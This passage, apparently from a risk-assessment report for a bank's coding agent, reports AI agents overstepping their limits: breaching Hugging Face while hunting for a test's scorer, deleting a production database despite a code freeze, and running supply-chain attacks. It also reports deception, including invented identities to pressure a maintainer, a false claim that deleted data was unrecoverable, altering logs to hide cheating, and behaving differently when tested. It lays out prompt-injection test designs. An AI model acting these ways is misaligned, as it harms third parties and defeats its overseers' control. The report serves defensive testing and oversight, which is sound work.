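The paper's summary gives refusal rates of 44.36% and 28.02%, but these seem to be mislabelled, because they match the average shares of direct requests that the agents carried out in the detailed results. The refusal rates in the table above are averages from those detailed results. The apparent error does not affect the main finding that rewording and revision raised the share of unsafe operations the agents carried out, by 26 to 29 percentage points.

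Commercial agents were also vulnerable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 carried out 69.8% of the operations supplied as code when asked directly, and 92.5% after rewording. Codex with GPT-5.1 carried out 79.7% and 96.7%, respectively. Some of the operations would do little damage, which may partly explain why the agents carried out so many when asked directly. These figures are not prompt-injection rates, because the requests came from the user.

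Refusal rates can also overstate the risk. For GPT-4o in one of the open-source agents, rewording the requests without revising them after failures cut refusals from 38% to 8%, but the share of operations carried out rose by less than one percentage point. Revising the wording after each failure raised that share from 60% to 94%. In another agent, GPT-4o refused only 5% of the reworded requests but carried out just 45%, because it tried many of the others and failed.

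This is a reason to be careful with Transurban's 96%. An agent that announces a harmful step may not have completed it, and an agent that refuses a direct request may still carry out the same operation later. To learn how often an attack does harm, an organisation has to check what the agent actually ran.

### An in-house attack test

As in the earlier trials, the bank should test the agent with the model, harness, permissions, skills, approval settings and safeguards it will have in real use. It should run the agent in an isolated copy of its development environment, with invented customers and fake passwords. A server that the bank controls can stand in for the attacker's. If a fake password reaches that server, the attack has succeeded, whatever the agent says in its final message.

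The testers should list every route an outsider's text could take to reach the agent, such as tickets, error messages, library manuals, web pages and skill files, and measure each one separately. They should choose specific harmful aims, such as reading the test database's password, sending it out or deleting a branch. A single average over all routes and aims would hide the combinations that matter most.

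Some of the attacks can come from published collections, so that the bank can compare products and repeat the test later. The rest should come from people who can see why each attempt failed and adapt. As in CAISI's study, they could develop their attacks on one set of tickets and use them on another. With 50 old tickets, the bank might give the attackers 20 to practise on and keep 30 for the measurement.

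Suppose the attackers make ten attempts on each of the 30 tickets, and nine of the 300 attempts succeed, a rate of 3% per attempt. The attackers succeeded on 3% of the tickets if all nine successes were on one ticket, but on 30% if they were on nine different tickets. The bank should report the rate per ticket as well as the rate per attempt, along with the number of attempts, because the rate per attempt is the same in both cases.

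For each attempt, the testers should record how far the attack got:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent read the planted text | Record of the files and pages it opened |
| The agent said it would comply | Its messages |
| The agent tried to do it | Record of commands and network requests |
| A control stopped it | Sandbox or firewall log |
| The harm occurred | Fake password on the test server, or a deleted branch |

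The records of commands and network requests should come from software that the agent can't alter. If the agent never read the planted text, the attempt doesn't measure its resistance. If the agent tried to send the password and the firewall stopped it, no harm occurred, but the bank now knows that it is relying on the firewall. Repeating those attempts in the isolated environment with the firewall off would show how much would get through if someone misconfigured the firewall.

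Each run should continue until the agent finishes or reaches the limit it would have in real use, since a shorter limit could end the run before the harm occurs, as probably happened in Transurban's test. Two people should independently read any log that the software can't classify. The bank should also run the same tickets without attacks, and with harmless skill files, because an agent that rejects every setup step would pass the attack test but be useless to developers.

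The test should look like ordinary work, because a model might behave differently when a task looks like a test. Real past tickets and realistic fake passwords would help. Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate may be well above zero, especially after only a few hundred attempts. The bank should repeat the test whenever the model, harness or permissions change, and ask the attackers for new attacks each time, since the new version may already resist the old ones.

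## UK AISI's tests and the Hugging Face breach: agents that go beyond their task

Attack tests cover harm that somebody plans, but a coding agent can also take damaging actions outside its task when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems while trying to complete their assigned tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in its own tests that month and again in September.

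AISI's published rates range from 0% to 29.2%, depending on the model and the test. They all come from hacking tasks with safety filters switched off, so a bank can't use any of them as the rate for its own coding agent. But the incidents show which situations lead agents to exceed their task, and a bank can recreate those situations with ordinary tickets.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells.

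According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they found exposed online, ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents (58%) had joined the attack. Because one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, the 58% is not the chance that an agent working alone would go out of scope. The repeated-exposure formula leaves out this kind of dependence.

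Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A stolen file does the victim the same harm whatever the motive, but the motive helps predict where an agent might go. When an agent works on a coding ticket, the automatic tests that its change has to pass play the role of the scorer, so a bank should watch for attempts to read or alter them.

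OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of earlier events therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

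OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, and disclosed it the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It withdrew ExploitGym, stopped all training and use of the research model, and began rebuilding its sandboxes with several independent layers of control. In August, OpenAI introduced monitors that read the written reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, whenever that model works as an agent. If the monitors detect a risky action, they alert a security team that can interrupt the work.

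### Tasks that the agents couldn't complete

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work on a task. Hard tasks take longer, so these two findings may overlap.

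OpenAI reviewed its training records and found similar behaviour in tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to publish a post on a test social-media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. In May, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not reach, and tried to get around the block on internet access.

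OpenAI's training process had rewarded some of this behaviour, including the change to the post's time, and such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. A bank may learn more from these small cases than from the breach, because developers often write tickets that refer to a missing file or ask for something the agent's tools can't do.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

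On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been running an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of hidden data. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called the agent's behaviour the clearest example it had seen of sustained and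 potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

AISI's counts also give a rate for each model. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples, and assume the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
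| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall 8.2% depends on how many times AISI happened to run each model. With more Mythos runs it would probably have been higher.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages, accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort. If, because of this clustering, the 122 runs gave only as much information as 41 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

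AISI also made errors in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to conclude it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But in some other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope, so impossible tasks can't be the only cause.

OpenAI responded that the prompt had identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. This is consistent with AISI's acknowledgement that it had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Most human testers would probably understand that a list of permitted networks excludes an unrelated open-source project, but a bank should not assume that an agent will read the list that way. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of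 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible but can't fully explain them, because five other models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. Those models may have lacked the skill to try anything similar, and a rare behaviour could easily fail to appear in 44 runs.

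### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during the company's own hacking tests. A later Anthropic assessment covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As in the other tests, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

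These incidents are weaker evidence that a model will disregard its scope, because Claude had false information about what was real. A written assurance of isolation cannot replace checking the connection, and the incidents are good evidence of that. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to recognise misconduct by others.

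### AISI's simulation in September

AISI next tested for the same behaviour in a full simulation, where agents could not reach anyone real. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. So when the model began, the permitted methods already seemed to have failed.

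Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, though other counts would fit too. If each model had 48 independent runs, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol.

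AISI then repeated the test with tighter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is an improvement only if someone can refuse, so a bank that automatically approves its agent's routine requests could have the same problem.

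OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, citing a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding finds OpenAI's comparison of the two models unintentionally comical. But Astra could behave better than Sol on OpenAI's coding tasks and still behave worse in AISI's hacking exercise.

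The 29.2% figure counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to go out of scope. In December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Some of Sol's attacks in the September test may therefore have failed for lack of skill. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol, whether or not it completed an attack.

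### What carries over to a bank's coding agent

Agents should break into systems much less often during ordinary programming work than during hacking exercises. A hacking exercise already authorises the agent to attack something, so attacking one more system is a smaller step than it would be for an agent correcting a date check. Agents also commit milder violations. They looked up fixes during SusVibes despite an instruction not to, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a July AISI study that found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. For a bank, the more likely problem is an agent that reads a file it shouldn't, or uses a password not meant for it to get past an error.

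Safeguards appear to make a large difference. After the breach, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from one of its commercial products, and found that the agent's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold. The report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. OpenAI also tried an automatic reviewer that it recommends to Codex customers, in which a second model checks any command that needs extra permissions. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

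These are a company's preliminary experiments on its own products. How many failures remain after a hundredfold reduction depends on the starting rate. A rate of 30% would fall to 30 failures in 10,000 tasks, and a rate of 1% would fall to one. A bank that connects the model to its own harness, or leaves the reviewer switched off, may get none of this protection.

Cyber classifiers may also do little about the violations a bank is most likely to see. They screen for hacking, but an agent that deletes the wrong branch or opens a customer file with a valid password may be using ordinary commands.

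Most of the evidence comes from models or configurations that customers could not buy. AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is a reason to expect lower rates of this behaviour from a released product, but the product may use the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in July, and agents running it with reduced safeguards read protected data at Hugging Face.

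AISI's December result is relevant to how much an organisation could lose if an agent goes beyond its task. AISI told the agents to break in, so the result measures only what they could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no security team to respond, AISI had turned off some of the network's protections, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

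Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said that progress in AI models had changed the risk calculation for all organisations. A bank that has relied on barriers inside its network to contain a misbehaving agent should trust them less than it would have a year ago. Its network probably contains configuration errors too, and an agent that runs for many hours may find them.

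### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September result. A model might behave better because it predicts that someone will examine the run, or worse because it treats the people and systems as fake. Astra's true rate under the same conditions could therefore be above or below 29.2%. AISI also could not be certain when the agent in its July runs recognised that it was acting in the real world.

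An agent can learn a lot from its test environment. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent could recognise a bank's test copy just as easily, because the customers would be invented and there would be no real traffic. Anthropic's November models suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did.

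If an agent sometimes recognises that it is being tested, the test can greatly understate how often it goes out of scope. Suppose it recognises the test in a share s of runs and always stays in scope in those, but goes out of scope at a rate r in the rest. The test will then record a rate of r × (1 − s). If r is 4% and s is 75%, the bank will see a rate of 1%.

Suppose the bank sees no out-of-scope actions in 300 independent runs. It could normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. But if the agent recognised the test in 225 of those runs, only the other 75 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 3.9%. The bank could search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of usable runs could be lower than 75.

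### Testing for out-of-scope actions

A bank can run these tests in the isolated environment it built for the attack test, this time without planting malicious instructions. Each ticket should look like ordinary work and contain an obstacle or a chance to go beyond the task.

| Test | Example | Acceptable result | Out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Correct a report whose source file no longer exists | The agent explains what is missing and stops | It searches systems that the ticket doesn't cover |
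| Blocked route | Update a library that the firewall won't let it download | It reports the block or asks for access | It looks for another way out |
| Decoy credential | Fix a date check in a folder that also holds a fake administrator password | It leaves the password alone | It tries to log in with the password |

The decoy password should belong to a fake account that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Opening the file that contains the password need not count as a failure, since the agent may have to read the whole folder to do its work.

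As in the attack test, testers should score what the agent does and ignore its final message, counting any attempt at an out-of-scope action even if the firewall stops it. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to hide cheating from automatic graders, though none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately used.

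The bank should pair each obstructed ticket with an otherwise identical ticket that has no obstacle. Suppose the agent goes out of scope on six of 100 obstructed tickets and on none of the unobstructed ones. The estimated rate for obstructed tickets is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%. If the bank handles 10,000 tickets a year and expects 3% of them to contain a similar obstacle, the agent will face 300 obstructed tickets, and the bank should expect about 18 out-of-scope actions a year, with a range of roughly 8 to 37. The bank has to estimate the 3% from its own ticket history. Most of the 18 actions might be harmless, so the bank should also record what each action could have reached.

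The time limit also matters, because OpenAI saw more out-of-bounds behaviour when agents could work for longer. If software will answer some of the agent's requests in real use, the same software should answer them in the test. The bank could run each ticket with its usual instructions and again with an explicit list of permitted systems to see how much the wording helps.

Someone should watch the runs live and be able to stop them. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity in its July tests three days after it began, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. Testers should also read a sample of the logs from runs that passed. AISI based its September test on an earlier incident, and warns that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

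## The Replit deletion and the AWS outage: how permissions set the size of a loss

Rates of out-of-scope actions help estimate how often an agent will do something it shouldn't, but the size of the resulting loss depends largely on what the agent's accounts allow it to do. Two incidents in live systems illustrate this. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held live data. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers reportedly let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented both losses.

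### Replit: one database for testing and for customers

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, and was using Replit's agent to build an app for its members. According to SaaStr, the deletion came after nine days of work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Gizmodo reported that it later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Its access is better documented. Development and live use shared a single database, so the agent could write to the production database while it was developing the app. Lemkin hadn't expected this, so he didn't know that the agent's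 test commands could destroy real records.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he retrieved it himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The lasting loss was small only because the saved versions survived the deletion. If the agent had been able to delete those too, as it claimed to have done, the records might have been lost permanently.

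Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Replit's current documentation describes much stricter permissions. The agent can't modify the production database, and for most apps it can read live data only through a read-only copy. But it can still read customers' records, and it can change the structure of the development database. Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. If the agent drops a column in development and the user approves the change, publishing deletes the customers' data in that column. Replit flags such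 changes and lets the user test them on a copy first.

Some older apps stayed exposed for longer. Under Replit's previous system, a copied app used the same database as the original, including in their published versions. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after the deletion.

### AWS: an agent with an engineer's permissions

The Financial Times reported the AWS outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. The press accounts do not describe the task in more detail.

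Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required, according to the newspaper's text reposted in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon disputes the report and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

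The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems, but the incident is too poorly documented to use in a risk assessment.

### Does it matter whether the AI was the cause?

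Amazon has a strong argument. An engineer or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and replacing Kiro with a better model would have left the role misconfigured. Amazon's explanation is the useful one for an assessor who wants to know how much damage was possible, because the role set the limit whoever or whatever used it.

The explanation helps less in estimating how often such damage will happen. A role with too many permissions does no harm until someone or something uses them. In its reply, Amazon does not explain why Kiro deleted the environment or deny that it did. An experienced engineer might have chosen a less drastic fix. If so, giving the role to an agent made the event more likely, though it did not change the maximum loss.

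Speed can also raise the likelihood of a loss. Suppose that one change in 10,000 is destructive, whether a person or an agent makes it. An engineer who makes 500 changes a year has about a 5% chance of making at least one destructive change. An agent that makes 5,000 has about a 39% chance. *Balancing speed and safety*, by AWS security staff, similarly says that AI agents amplify the old problem of code reaching production without checks.

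An assessor should therefore record both causes. If the bank classifies every such event as user error, its incident records will show no failures involving agents, however many occur. If it blames only the agent, it may change suppliers and leave the faulty role in place.

The same disagreement arose over outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. According to a press report quoted by OSnews, one note mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

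According to Fortune (2026), Amazon responded that only one incident involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". The public record doesn't identify the permission involved, so these outages are weaker evidence than the other two cases. But Amazon again blamed how far one error could spread, which an organisation controls when it assigns permissions.

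### What a benchmark score would have missed

No published score would have predicted the Replit deletion. SWE-bench and SusVibes grade only the finished code, and neither involves a live database. AISI's rates of out-of-scope actions are more relevant, but they date from a year later and were measured in hacking exercises. Some agents looked up answers on SusVibes despite an instruction not to, which is a better warning because Lemkin was also relying on written instructions. Even so, their behaviour could not have shown anyone that Replit used one database for two purposes.

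An agent that very rarely failed could still have caused the deletion. If it had run 5,000 commands during the project and only one had done serious harm, its failure rate would have been 0.02%. Removing its permission to delete production records would have prevented the loss, however often the agent failed.

In the AWS case, a benchmark could even have been misleading. An agent that deleted a broken test environment and started again could still pass, since that may be a sensible fix when the environment is disposable. In the live service, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion. The peer review that Amazon has since introduced might also have prevented it, if the reviewer had understood what the agent was about to do.

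### What an agent can read, change, delete and send

A team can work out an agent's blast radius by listing what each of the agent's accounts can read, change, delete and send. The list should include backups. It should also include accounts the agent could reach by finding a password, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials they had found exposed online.

Some losses require a combination of the four abilities. An agent can leak a customer file only if it can both read the file and send it somewhere, so removing either ability prevents the leak. An agent can delete the file without being able to read or send it. The table applies the list to the bank's agent that corrects the payment form, under three possible set-ups.

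| | Sandboxed copy | Pull requests only | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Copied code and invented customers | The real repository, including any password left in it | Live customer records and passwords |
| Change | The copy | Its own branch, and live code if a reviewer merges the change | Live code, data and settings |
| Delete | The copy | Its own branch, and live data if a merged change deletes it | Databases, servers and perhaps backups |
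| Send | Nothing, if the network is closed | The pull request, and whatever the firewall allows | Anything the accounts permit, perhaps including payments |
| Recovery | Make a new copy | Close the pull request or undo the merge | Restore a backup that the agent couldn't reach |

If the Replit agent had been working on a sandboxed copy, it would have destroyed only some test records. A sandbox is the safest set-up, but somebody still has to take the finished code out of it, and that code may contain a vulnerability.

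An agent limited to pull requests has no production password, but its code may run with one after a reviewer merges it. For example, a pull request might include a script that deletes an old table, and the bank's release software would run that script with its own permissions when the new version goes live. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring a separate approval for any change that deletes data, and by testing the change on a copy of the database first.

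It is hard to justify giving an agent production credentials to correct a date check. When a task does need live data, the bank can often grant less than a full account, such as read-only access to one table for an hour. This is called least privilege, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists it as the first of ten principles for managing risks from agents. AWS's security staff recommend giving each connection to an outside tool its own restricted credential instead of the developer's. Such limits work equally well whether the agent makes a mistake or an attacker has hijacked it through a malicious skill file.

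### Why an approval prompt is weaker than missing access

Many coding agents can ask a person for approval before they run a command. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default. This did not prevent the deletion in December, so either the setting was off, or somebody approved the deletion or an action that led to it. A role without the delete permission would have blocked the deletion in either case.

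People who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. AWS's security staff call this consent fatigue and warn that reviewers who have to check every change begin to approve by reflex. They give no figure for how often this happens, and a high approval rate wouldn't prove that reviewers had stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless.

A bank could measure how often its developers approve harmful requests from an agent by planting some among ordinary ones in a test environment. If the developers approved four of 40 planted requests, the estimated approval rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%. At the estimated rate, if the live agent made 20 harmful requests a year, developers would approve two of them on average. If the bank removed the agent's permission to run the harmful commands, they would fail even if developers approved all 20 requests.

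Even someone who reads every approval prompt carefully can approve a harmful command, because a prompt usually shows the command and may not show its consequences. Lemkin didn't know that development and live use shared a database. If the agent had asked him to approve a command that cleared the development database, he could have read it closely, agreed, and lost the same records.

Withholding access can also fail as a safeguard, because the agent's account may have permissions the bank doesn't know about. Amazon says its engineer had broader permissions than expected. The bank should therefore have someone sign in with the agent's account and try to read, change, delete and send harmless items created for the test. This test doesn't involve the model, and the bank should repeat it whenever someone changes the account's role.

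Prompts remain useful for actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, especially irreversible ones. Each prompt is likely to get more attention when there are fewer of them. AWS's security staff suggest letting automatic checks handle many low-risk changes and leaving decisions that need judgement to people.

### The AI Risk Quadrant's scores for 100 agents

The June 2026 edition of the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) tries to score permissions and defences across the whole market, covering 100 agents in ten classes. Coding agents rank second in capability and eighth in defence, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. Capability here seems to mean how much an agent can reach and do, not how well it writes code. The same article quotes the project's leader, Eugene Neelou, as placing coding agents among the two classes with the weakest defences.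 That conflicts with a rank of eighth out of ten, though both put coding agents near the bottom for defence.

Help Net Security describes the producers as independent researchers, but Adversa AI, a company that secures AI agents, leads the project. The project lists contributors and reviewers from organisations including NIST, the US standards agency, and the technology company Cisco. Adversa benefits if buyers conclude that agents lack defences, but it has published its scoring rules, so others can check them.

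The scorers rely on public evidence about each product and don't attack the agents. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* says they score an agent's default configuration, so an optional sandbox earns no points. They rate five kinds of defence from 0 to 3, with a maximum of 2 if the only evidence is the vendor's documentation. An approval system can't score above 1 if users can bypass it in one step, such as by clicking an "always allow" button.

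*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. The figure is the share of defence points that no published research, inspectable code or documented compliance supports. It doesn't mean that 83% of defences fail, but a bank should ask the vendor for evidence or test the defences itself.

Neelou and colleagues also report that whether an agent can execute tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Part of that relationship comes from the scoring, because the ability to run code makes up 20% of the blast-radius score. They estimate that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and that isolating the agent in a container or the cloud cuts it by a factor of about six. These estimates appear to be based on comparisons of the index's own scores, so a sandbox wouldn't necessarily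 reduce a bank's losses by the same amount.

The blast-radius score is a weighted average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 4 and then converted to a ten-point scale. The table shows one reasonable way to score the bank's three set-ups.

| Factor and weight | Sandboxed copy | Pull requests only | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code (20%) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to files (15%) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
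| Network access (20%) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Access to credentials (15%) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Acting without approval (15%) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to deployment (15%) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Blast radius (out of 10) | 1.8 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

The order is sensible, but the score can't measure a loss in money or records. A production account that reaches 1,200 customers gets the same 8.3 as one that reaches 12 million.

AIRQ's headline score could mislead a bank badly. It combines blast radius (B), attack surface (A, how easily someone could compromise the agent) and defence (D, out of 15):

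AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the headline score is B. At that level of defence, the set-up with the sandboxed copy would score 1.8 and the one with production credentials 8.3. Adversa labels a headline score below 3 "critical risk" and one of 6 or more "minimal risk", so the set-up with the most dangerous permissions would get the best label. Adversa designed the score to reward powerful agents with adequate defences and to penalise limited ones. That may help a company that wants the most capable agent it can defend, but a bank trying to limit its losses should use the separate scores for blast radius and defence.

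The bank also needs to adjust those scores for its own configuration. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer sets it up. They found that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. If such an agent deleted the bank's database, a log might help the bank find out what happened, but the bank would need a backup to recover the data.

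## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026: agents for low-risk tasks only

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, six national cyber agencies advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They did not base this limit on benchmark scores. They think current tests can't reliably show that an agent is secure, so much of the guidance is about limiting the damage an insecure agent could do.

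The agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of the UK (NCSC) and New Zealand (NCSC-NZ), and two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

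The guidance consists of voluntary recommendations, and the agencies disclaim responsibility for losses from relying on them. A bank can depart from the advice, though whoever accepts the residual risk should record why. The guidance covers every kind of agent built on a language model, so most of its examples concern procurement, customer support or software updates.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes. The table gives a shortened example of each from the guidance and suggests where a bank could look for evidence about its own coding agent.

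| Class of risk | The agencies' example | Where a bank could look |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and can then approve payments | The agent's accounts and permissions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up that are no longer valid | A review of the set-up, and attempts to misuse the agent's account |
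| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts | Attack success rates and rates of out-of-scope actions |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact and others act on it | A test of all the connected agents together |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused an error | An attempt to reconstruct a past run from its logs |

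Published figures help mainly with the behaviour class. The other four classes depend mostly on how the organisation sets the agent up. None of the five deals specifically with vulnerabilities in the code an agent writes, so a bank can't rely on the list alone to assess a coding agent.

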